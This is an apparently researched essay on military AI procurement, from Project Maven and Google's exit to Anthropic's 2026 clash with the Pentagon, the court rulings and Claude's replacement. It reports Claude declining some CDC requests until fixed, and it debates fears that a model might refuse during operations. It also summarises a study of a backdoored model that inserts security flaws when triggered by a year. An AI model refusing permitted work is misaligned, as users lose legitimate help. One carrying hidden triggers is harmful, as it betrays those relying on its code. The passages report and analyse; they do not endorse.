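On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had not used Maven for the strike. A member of the Maven team later wrote on LinkedIn that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the effort to put AI on drone video. If he is right, Google's withdrawal led to deaths, the opposite of what the protesters intended.

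His claim depends on four others:

1. Google's departure delayed Maven substantially.
2. Without the delay, Maven would have been running on the drone video over Kabul that day.
3. The software would have noticed something important that the analysts missed.
4. The officers in charge would have seen its warning in time and called off the strike.

The first two look doubtful. Google's contract had ended 29 months before the strike, and other companies had been building models for most of that time. Maven had reached at least eight sites in Afghanistan in 2018. Many units were reluctant to use Maven, which may explain its absence from Kabul better than anything Google did.

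On the third, the analysts had followed the car for hours through high-resolution cameras and watched several men load it with large bundles. According to Time, they took the bundles for explosives. They could see the bundles clearly but misjudged what they were, and a model that drew boxes labelled "person" and "vehicle" would not have corrected that mistake. A critic quoted by The Intercept (2021) said such strikes are "almost always an intelligence assessment problem".

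The one piece of evidence on the other side comes from the air force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said. He reported that the video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch, and that a viewer could easily miss the child in real time. Object detection is meant to catch such details. The military could test whether Maven would have marked the child before the launch by running the recorded video through the version that existed in August 2021. It would also need to run the software on similar videos, because officers would soon learn to ignore a system that kept reporting children who were not there.

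Outsiders cannot run this test with what the military has released. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes 66 redacted pages from a US Central Command investigation, which the newspaper obtained by suing. Even a successful test would settle only the third point. It would not show Maven's overall effect on civilian deaths, since a system that finds targets faster can lead commanders to order more strikes.

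### From drone video to targeting

Maven grew most after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The US army's 18th Airborne Corps had been testing Palantir's display since 2020 and now used it to find Russian forces. The corps passed their locations to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a phrase that avoided calling them targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year army contract, worth up to $480 million, for the Maven Smart System. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion. That month Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the agency in charge of Maven's image-recognition work, said Maven had more than 20,000 active users. The agency has a $700 million contract just for labelling training data. NATO acquired its own version of the system in the spring of 2025.

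Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the system now takes in 179 streams of data, including intercepted signals as well as pictures. An official told her that image recognition had raised the number of targets American forces could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. One of those models was Anthropic's Claude. The figures measure speed and give little indication of how many of the targets were correct or whether hitting them helped to win a war. They also come from an agency that helps run the programme.

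Some of Maven's suppliers are now harder to replace than others. The Pentagon can ask several companies for a better image-recognition model, but every combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations in each region) now uses Palantir's display. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, worries that Palantir has become too central to replace. Its withdrawal today would be much more disruptive than Google's was, because Google left when Maven was a small experiment with several willing bidders.

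### Google's return

Google resumed large-scale defence work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. In April 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

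Under the 2026 agreement, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said the agreement also obliges Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Google had refused to renew a contract for analysing drone video in 2018, but in 2026 it accepted broader uses with little power to object to any of them.

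About 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later rose to around 1,000. Google did not change course. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organise. Technology companies had also set up separate divisions for government work and hired veterans for them, so fewer employees had to do work they objected to.

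A company that withdraws alone keeps losing sales, while its refusal has less effect as rivals take over the work. Suppose Google had given up $250 million a year, the figure its executives expected. Over seven years it would have lost $1.75 billion in sales, while the Pentagon went without the product for perhaps a few months. Rivals also gain security clearances, experience and contacts, which makes it harder for the company to return later. Its managers can fairly ask what the refusal still achieves. If every capable supplier had refused, the refusals would have continued to have some effect, although each supplier would have been tempted to accept the work and take the whole market.

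There is only indirect evidence that this is why Google changed its mind. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms, and Nolan points out that Google could cite this to defend its own deal. The emails from 2018 show that its executives cared about the government cloud market, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated. But when Google dropped its pledge in 2025, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior AI executives, gave a different reason, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

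Manson also puts more weight on China. She told The Wire China that the US military and Congress had deliberately pressed technology companies to see defence work as patriotic. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, had gone further and called Google's behaviour "seemingly treasonous". Political pressure, commercial rivalry, employees' weaker influence and the new market for AI opened by ChatGPT's success all pushed companies towards defence work, and no public document separates their effects.

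Apple is a partial counterexample. It ended Xnor.ai's work on Maven in 2020, and six years later Manson wrote that it "has said no" to defence work, even though its rivals had long been doing it. Apple earns most of its money from consumers and does not compete for large government cloud contracts, so refusing costs it much less. Competition seems to push a company to reverse its withdrawal mainly when it wants other business from the same customer.

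### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled services that the Israeli intelligence unit was still using, whereas Google had let its contract run out. The two cases also involved different states and different kinds of service. Cutting off a service in use should disrupt a customer more than letting a contract expire, but the unit had a warning. The Guardian published its report on 6 August, seven weeks before Microsoft acted, and later reported that the unit appeared to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days. The newspaper put the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes, which would take about a week to copy over a connection of 100 gigabits a second.

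A recording is the same on any company's servers, so storage is even easier to replace than Maven's image-recognition models, which engineers had to maintain and retrain. If the reported plan to move the recordings to Amazon went ahead, the unit kept its archive, and Microsoft's refusal only changed where it was stored. The larger loss may have been the AI services that Microsoft disabled at the same time, because the unit would have had to rebuild any tools that depended on them. Neither Microsoft nor the Israeli military has said what those tools did or how long it took to replace them.

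## 2025–2026: Anthropic refuses terms and the Pentagon threatens compulsion

Anthropic wanted to keep selling Claude to the Pentagon but refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and launches a strike without a person deciding. Its old terms already contained both limits, and it declined to sign new terms that left them out. It did not let a contract expire, as Google had in 2019, or switch off services, as Microsoft had in 2025. The Pentagon threatened to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits, then excluded it instead. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful.

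### How the dispute unfolded

The fullest chronology is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited the two disputed uses.

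That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its contracts for AI services. Emil Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, continued to exchange draft wording until early March.

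The talks became harder after the Pentagon heard that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic gave the appeals court media reports identifying the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Lin found nothing to show whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral, or that anyone at the company had tried to stop the use. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

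Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and the department's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

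Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation online and added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later admitted that he had no statutory power to impose this boycott.

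After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its notices on 4 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Claude from all systems within 180 days, which gave them until early September. Lin dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarising the appeals court's account, dates it to 6 March.

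### The two sides' arguments

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can lawfully buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and AI could combine them into profiles of almost everyone. The objection to autonomous warfare would weaken as models became more reliable, but the objection to surveillance would grow stronger because more capable models would also be better at surveillance.

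Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it found Anthropic's limits unacceptable. The company was therefore claiming a right to choose what it sold, which is more modest than the "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" that Hegseth accused it of wanting.

The Pentagon replied that in practice the difference was small. Once soldiers depend on a product, a supplier's limit on its use can stop an operation. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. One of its fellows, Joel Thayer, said that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael recalled a December meeting where Anthropic's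 leaders said the department could call in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. They may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander with minutes to act would reasonably see it as a delay.

The department also argued that Anthropic's control over Claude could make it fail during an operation. Michael warned in his memo that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour during a battle. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, told Lin in March that the government worried Anthropic would "manipulate the software" so that it did not work as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

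This argument combined three technical claims, some much stronger than others. One, that Anthropic could interfere with a working system, was wrong. Once the company hands over a finished model, it cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the department asks it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department tests before use. The government offered no evidence against this and stopped pressing the claim.

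The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version of its model. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that at a hearing in July they called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque". The danger is real in principle. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the department controls when it installs a new version.

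The Pentagon's claim that Claude might openly refuse a task was better supported. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude had declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The department's tests can catch refusals in situations its testers anticipate, but they cannot cover everything that might happen in a war. Dropping two clauses from the contract would not have removed this risk either, because the contract's terms do not change how the model behaves.

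### Whether the Defense Production Act could have worked

The government had used the Defense Production Act on AI developers once before. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used it to require the makers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Hegseth went further than Biden because he wanted the product itself, on terms Anthropic had refused. His threat could have meant any of three orders.

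The simplest order would have required Anthropic to deliver its existing model. The act covers services and technical information as well as physical goods, and Anthropic already sold Claude Gov to the department, so it could not have said that it no longer supplied the product. But the order would have gained the Pentagon very little, because Anthropic was willing to keep selling Claude Gov with the two limits. It would have mattered if the company had tried to withdraw altogether or had kept a newer model from the department. Commerce Department rules let a supplier turn down an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which would probably protect a model that had never been released.

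An order to drop the two contract limits is closest to what Hegseth described, and it raises the hardest legal question. A supplier may refuse a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that a usage policy is such a term, since its civilian customers accept a stricter one. It could also have argued that the priority power lets the government put its order ahead of others but not change what it is buying.

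The government would have answered that "terms of sale" means things like price, payment and warranty. Otherwise any supplier could escape the act by printing "not for military use" on its invoices, as Mobay might have done with thionyl chloride. The act also has a separate power to allocate materials and services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. The argument about invoices is strong, but a judge might hesitate to find a power to rewrite software licences in rules designed for steel and machine parts. No court has had to decide the question.

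If the government had won, it would have obtained most of what it wanted from the current model. Both limits on Claude Gov were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing would have been the hardest for the government to defend. Anthropic could have argued that it sells no such model, although it already adapts a version, Claude Gov, for national security customers, which weakens that argument. It could also have argued that the values it trains into a model are expression, which the First Amendment stops the government from dictating. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI sought a court order under a different law to make it write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI dropped the case after someone else found a way into the phone, so the courts never settled the question.

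The practical difficulties would have been at least as serious. The Defense Production Act excludes contracts of employment, so the government could not have used it to keep researchers in their jobs. Those who stayed might have worked slowly or carelessly on a task whose quality is hard to check. The department would also have been ordering Anthropic to alter a model, although it said it feared that the company would secretly tamper with one.

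Any of these orders would have ended up in court. Anthropic sued over the designation on 9 March, and Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days later. Another court might have let an order stand during a war while the case continued. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the part of the designation it was reviewing, because it did not want to manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported.

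### Calling a company both essential and a risk

Like Sanders and Schneier, Lin thought Hegseth's threats to compel Anthropic and to exclude it contradicted each other. The department's later behaviour strengthened her doubts. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

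The two labels can both apply. An air force that depends on one foreign factory for an engine part might worry about the factory because of that dependence. The more the Pentagon relied on Claude, the more harm a refusal during an operation could do. A department that thought this way might well prefer to use Claude without limits, and to stop using it if that was impossible.

That defence works for a supplier whose product may be unreliable, but not so well for the accusation in Michael's memo that Anthropic was "a hostile party" that might hide backdoors in its software. Nobody who believed that would order the company to supply more software or tell its chief executive that a deal was close. The legal importance of this contradiction therefore depends on whether a supply-chain risk has to involve hostility, and the two statutes Hegseth used define the term differently.

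### The California ruling

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2011, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly for its limits. She wrote that a company does not become an adversary of the United States by stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

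She also found that Hegseth had not followed the law's procedure. The law required him to decide that no less intrusive measure would work and to explain that decision to Congress. He asserted that none would work, but never discussed an alternative. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

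Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael said in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. The department had worked under the same usage limits for two years without recording any supply-chain concerns. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, partly because the government's lawyers also said that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, which meant that signing the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk they described.

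The ruling overturned the designation under section 3252, Hegseth's boycott and most of the agencies' bans. Anthropic lost one claim, which relied partly on the Youngstown steel case, because it had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers when he told agencies to stop using Claude. Lin repeated that the Pentagon could drop Claude by ordinary means, as writers at Lawfare had also argued.

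The department did have one practical reason for wanting to do more than end its own agreement with Anthropic. Much of its use of Claude came through contractors who had built the model into their own products, and ending the agreement would not have removed Claude from those products. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo and that existing procurement rules already covered subcontractors.

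### The appeals court ruling

The other statute, section 4713 of title 41, is part of a 2018 law on the security of government technology purchases. Challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. On 25 September that court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

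Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Katsas held that training a model to refuse tasks is manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word. He had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions", as RedState quotes him, but he thought its motives irrelevant. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function, not why.

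That made refusals central to the case. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports Katsas's reasoning that, because Anthropic was willing and able to train its contractual limits into the model, the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage". His reasoning is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery, since the company could put new restrictions into the next version. But it does not explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than its rivals, which also train their models to refuse some requests.

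Henderson thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that under the majority's rule, a contractor can either agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her reading fits the statute's wording better. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, and courts often interpret such general phrases in light of the words before them. If ordinary design choices count as manipulation, every software company manipulates its products. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would do, but judges seldom second-guess such findings when national security is involved. The majority replies that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, seven years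 after it had used the narrower word "adversary", and that a court should give that change some effect.

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
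| Was the process fair? | No, because Anthropic had no chance to reply beforehand | Yes, because it had a fair chance to reply afterwards |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

The courts applied different statutes, which explains why they differed on who can pose a risk and whether motive matters. It cannot explain why they disagreed about the government's reasons for acting, which is largely a question of fact. But they were judging slightly different acts. Lin's case included Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, both full of insults, while the appeals court had to decide only whether the formal exclusion was lawful. A government can have a sound reason for dropping a supplier and also want to humiliate it. Even so, the courts' accounts of the same week are hard to reconcile.

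The appeals court's ruling matters more for the Pentagon because it lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Michael had claimed as much on 3 September, a week after Lin's decision, when he said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Lin's ruling protects the company's business with most other federal agencies and lets defence contractors keep using Claude for non-military work.

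### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objected to how the majority treated procedure. The law requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion unless there is an urgent national security need, and the majority had excused any shortfall because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes that passage from the petition. Under the majority's reasoning, a secretary who had already decided would never have to hear a contractor's response.

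The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to reconcile with the fifteen groups that had filed briefs for Anthropic before the September ruling, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

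Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed out that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. The court had not announced a decision by late November 2026, so the exclusion remained in force.

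### Why the Pentagon chose exclusion

The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. It has given no public reason, but an order to drop the limits would have been legally uncertain, and an order to retrain Claude would have relied on staff who opposed it. Hegseth had also said he had other vendors. If he believed that, he had little need to take these risks for one company's model.

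The Pentagon still needed Claude during the six-month phase-out. Trump warned Anthropic to be helpful in that period, or he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply". The government was still threatening compulsion, but now only to keep Anthropic working until new suppliers were ready. It did not have to act on the threat, because Amodei had offered from the start to help with a handover.

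Exclusion also put pressure on other companies, more directly than a compulsory order to Anthropic would have. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government did not rebut this estimate. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask about the consequences of dealing with Anthropic, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. By April, Google had accepted "any lawful purpose" wording without being ordered to.

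Anthropic did not give in to the threat. Most of its customers had nothing to do with the military. Its revenue grew during the spring, although by then Lin's injunction was protecting it from the broadest measures. A company that sold mainly to the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse.

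## 2026: how the Pentagon replaced Claude, and what it could not replace

On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to provide the department with AI for classified work. The Pentagon took seven more months to remove Claude from its systems, and announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The best rival model scored about as well as Claude on general tests, so most of the delay must have had causes other than model quality.

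### The new suppliers

OpenAI set out its main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February and amended on 2 March. xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, also reached an early agreement. Google followed in April.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, and added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements permit "lawful operational use" on networks that carry secret and more highly classified information, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

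The Pentagon's eight AI suppliers don't all sell the same thing. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide much of the computing that other companies' models run on, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, a family of openly published models that the Pentagon can modify itself. Reflection had not yet released a model. In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

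The Pentagon therefore had about three real substitutes, making the market more like that for thionyl chloride than that for napalm. Unlike the suppliers in 1990, all three companies wanted the work. Nemotron also gives the Pentagon some protection if the companies change their minds, since Nvidia cannot recall a copy the Pentagon already holds.

### Whether the terms changed as well

| Supplier | Date | Permitted use | Published limits | How the supplier can enforce them |
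|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Until February 2026 | Most defence work, including foreign intelligence and cyber operations | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | By contract only |
| OpenAI | 27 February, amended 2 March | "All lawful purposes" | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; no directing of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Its own filters, access only through the cloud, cleared staff |
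| Google | April | "Any lawful purpose" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Very little, since it must remove safeguards that block lawful uses |
| SpaceX (xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Announced 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | None in the Pentagon's announcement | Unknown, and close to nothing for open models |

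On surveillance, OpenAI got much of what Anthropic had wanted. Its amendment rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought, which was a use Amodei had worried about. But the words "deliberate" and "intentionally" leave room for surveillance that officials can describe as incidental.

Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get these terms, because the Pentagon had just excluded the only company whose model it could use on classified networks and wanted a replacement quickly. Public criticism of OpenAI's first version probably helped too. OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI developer, but Google's later wording is weaker, so any bargaining power the refusal created did not last long.

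OpenAI's contract is looser than Anthropic's on weapons. It forbids using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's rules even if they later change. The contract cites the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control is undated, so a court might have to decide which version of the policy applies.

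OpenAI puts more weight on its models running only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Relying on the cloud is a real obstacle for a drone whose radio is being jammed, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone with a working data link.

The enforcement column is awkward for the Pentagon, which had argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic could not reach a model after handing it over. OpenAI runs its own filters on a live service, updates them when it chooses and has staff watching, so it has far more power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic had. If the Pentagon's main fear had been a supplier's control over working software, OpenAI's terms should have worried it more. The department seems to have cared more about the principle that a company should not write its own list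 of forbidden uses.

*The Decoder* inferred in May that the other seven companies had accepted OpenAI's terms (*Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*). The inference looks wrong for Google, which has to remove safeguards that OpenAI may keep. TechSpot reports that several of the companies have said their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but their statements to the press do not bind the Pentagon. In July, Senator Warren's office asked the department about misuse of the new tools and how it would inform Congress and the public of its use of them (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

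The refusal changed the terms, mostly in the Pentagon's favour. Emil Michael told reporters in September that the department needs software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and that the free market and talks with industry can take care of any harms (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

### The missed deadline

The Pentagon's March order allowed 180 days for removing Claude, and that period ended at the start of September. In late August Michael said that the department had removed more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's software and would finish by the end of September, according to a Russian technology site's report, *Угроза нацбезопасности США почти устранена* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he put the figure at "about 90%" on 10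 September, so either the work had stalled for two weeks or the percentages were rough guesses.

The department also missed Michael's date, though only by days. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude in the last week of September. When the BBC asked about this, an official replied on 5 October that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC's account, republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, gives no reason for the overrun, and the official mentioned no extension or exemption. The removal had taken about 214 days, 34 more than the order allowed.

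The delay could have come from weaker rival models, the work of fitting a new model into existing systems, or security approval for classified networks.

### A capability gap of about zero

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9, a difference too small to mean much.

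The best score on the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a model that is *g* points behind the leader will reach the leader's present level in roughly *g* / 15 years. With a gap of zero, there is no lag. If Claude had been one point ahead, the lag would have been about 24 days, against a removal period of 180. Claude would have needed a lead of about 7.4 points for the other models' weakness to explain all 180 days, and it did not have that lead.

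Even a real gap in capability causes delay only if the buyer insists on waiting for an equal model. The Pentagon could have installed a slightly weaker model on the first day and put up with it for 24 days.

Slow installation can also create a gap where none existed. If the department chose a model in February and took 180 days to approve and install it, the model would be about 7 points behind the newest one by the time anybody could use it. Some of that loss would have happened anyway, because the department also tests each new version of Claude before installing it. Switching adds only the loss from the extra time that a new supplier's model needs compared with an update to Claude.

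The index is a limited guide to military usefulness. It averages over many subjects, so two models with the same score can differ widely at one task, such as finding flaws in software. It doesn't measure how often a model refuses requests or how well it works with a particular database. It also covers the public versions of models, which may differ from the versions on a secret network.

Michael told reporters that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He was defending his own decision and gave no test results, but speed matters in a war, and an average score on a general index does not measure it.

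Another American official, who asked not to be named, told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed GenAI.mil, saying they could not connect it to other software or an inbox, or build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves). The War Department had announced in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so that last restriction may not have applied to everyone. The platform's limits, rather than Claude, account for most of the difference, because a better model would do little for someone who has to copy every document into it by hand.

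### Fitting a new model into old systems

The evidence that integration caused delay is stronger. Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, estimated it would take more than a month just to start moving off Claude. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes Michael as saying of Claude that "this is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop".

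A system like Maven usually contains instructions that engineers wrote to suit its current model, and other parts of the program need the model's answers in a certain form. If a new model lays out a list of coordinates differently, the next step may fail or, worse, use a wrong number. Somebody has to test each use again after the model is changed, and a system that suggests targets needs more testing than one that drafts emails. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the time the removal took showed that "these things are not just plug and play".

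Some of Anthropic's other defence customers seem to have moved away from Claude sooner than the Pentagon. Within days of Hegseth's announcement, an investor in defence start-ups said that companies in his portfolio were already replacing Claude, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They had much the same rival models to choose from, so if those models had caused the Pentagon's difficulties, the start-ups should have struggled too. But their products were probably simpler, and the investor said only that they had started replacing Claude.

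Accounts conflict on whether Maven still used Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". Several of the BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven, and said people were still using Claude in late September. Both accounts may be partly right, because one source had seen Maven demonstrated earlier in the year, before the change Michael described, and the late uses of Claude may have been in other systems. The Pentagon has published nothing that would settle the question.

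The dispute also left Palantir in a stronger position. The Pentagon decided to make Palantir's Maven a "program of record" while the system was still using Claude to analyse its data, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). That status brings steady funding and speeds Maven's adoption across the forces. Michael has said that relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of which company supplied the model. The Pentagon now has several models but still relies on one main platform to run them.

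### Security approval

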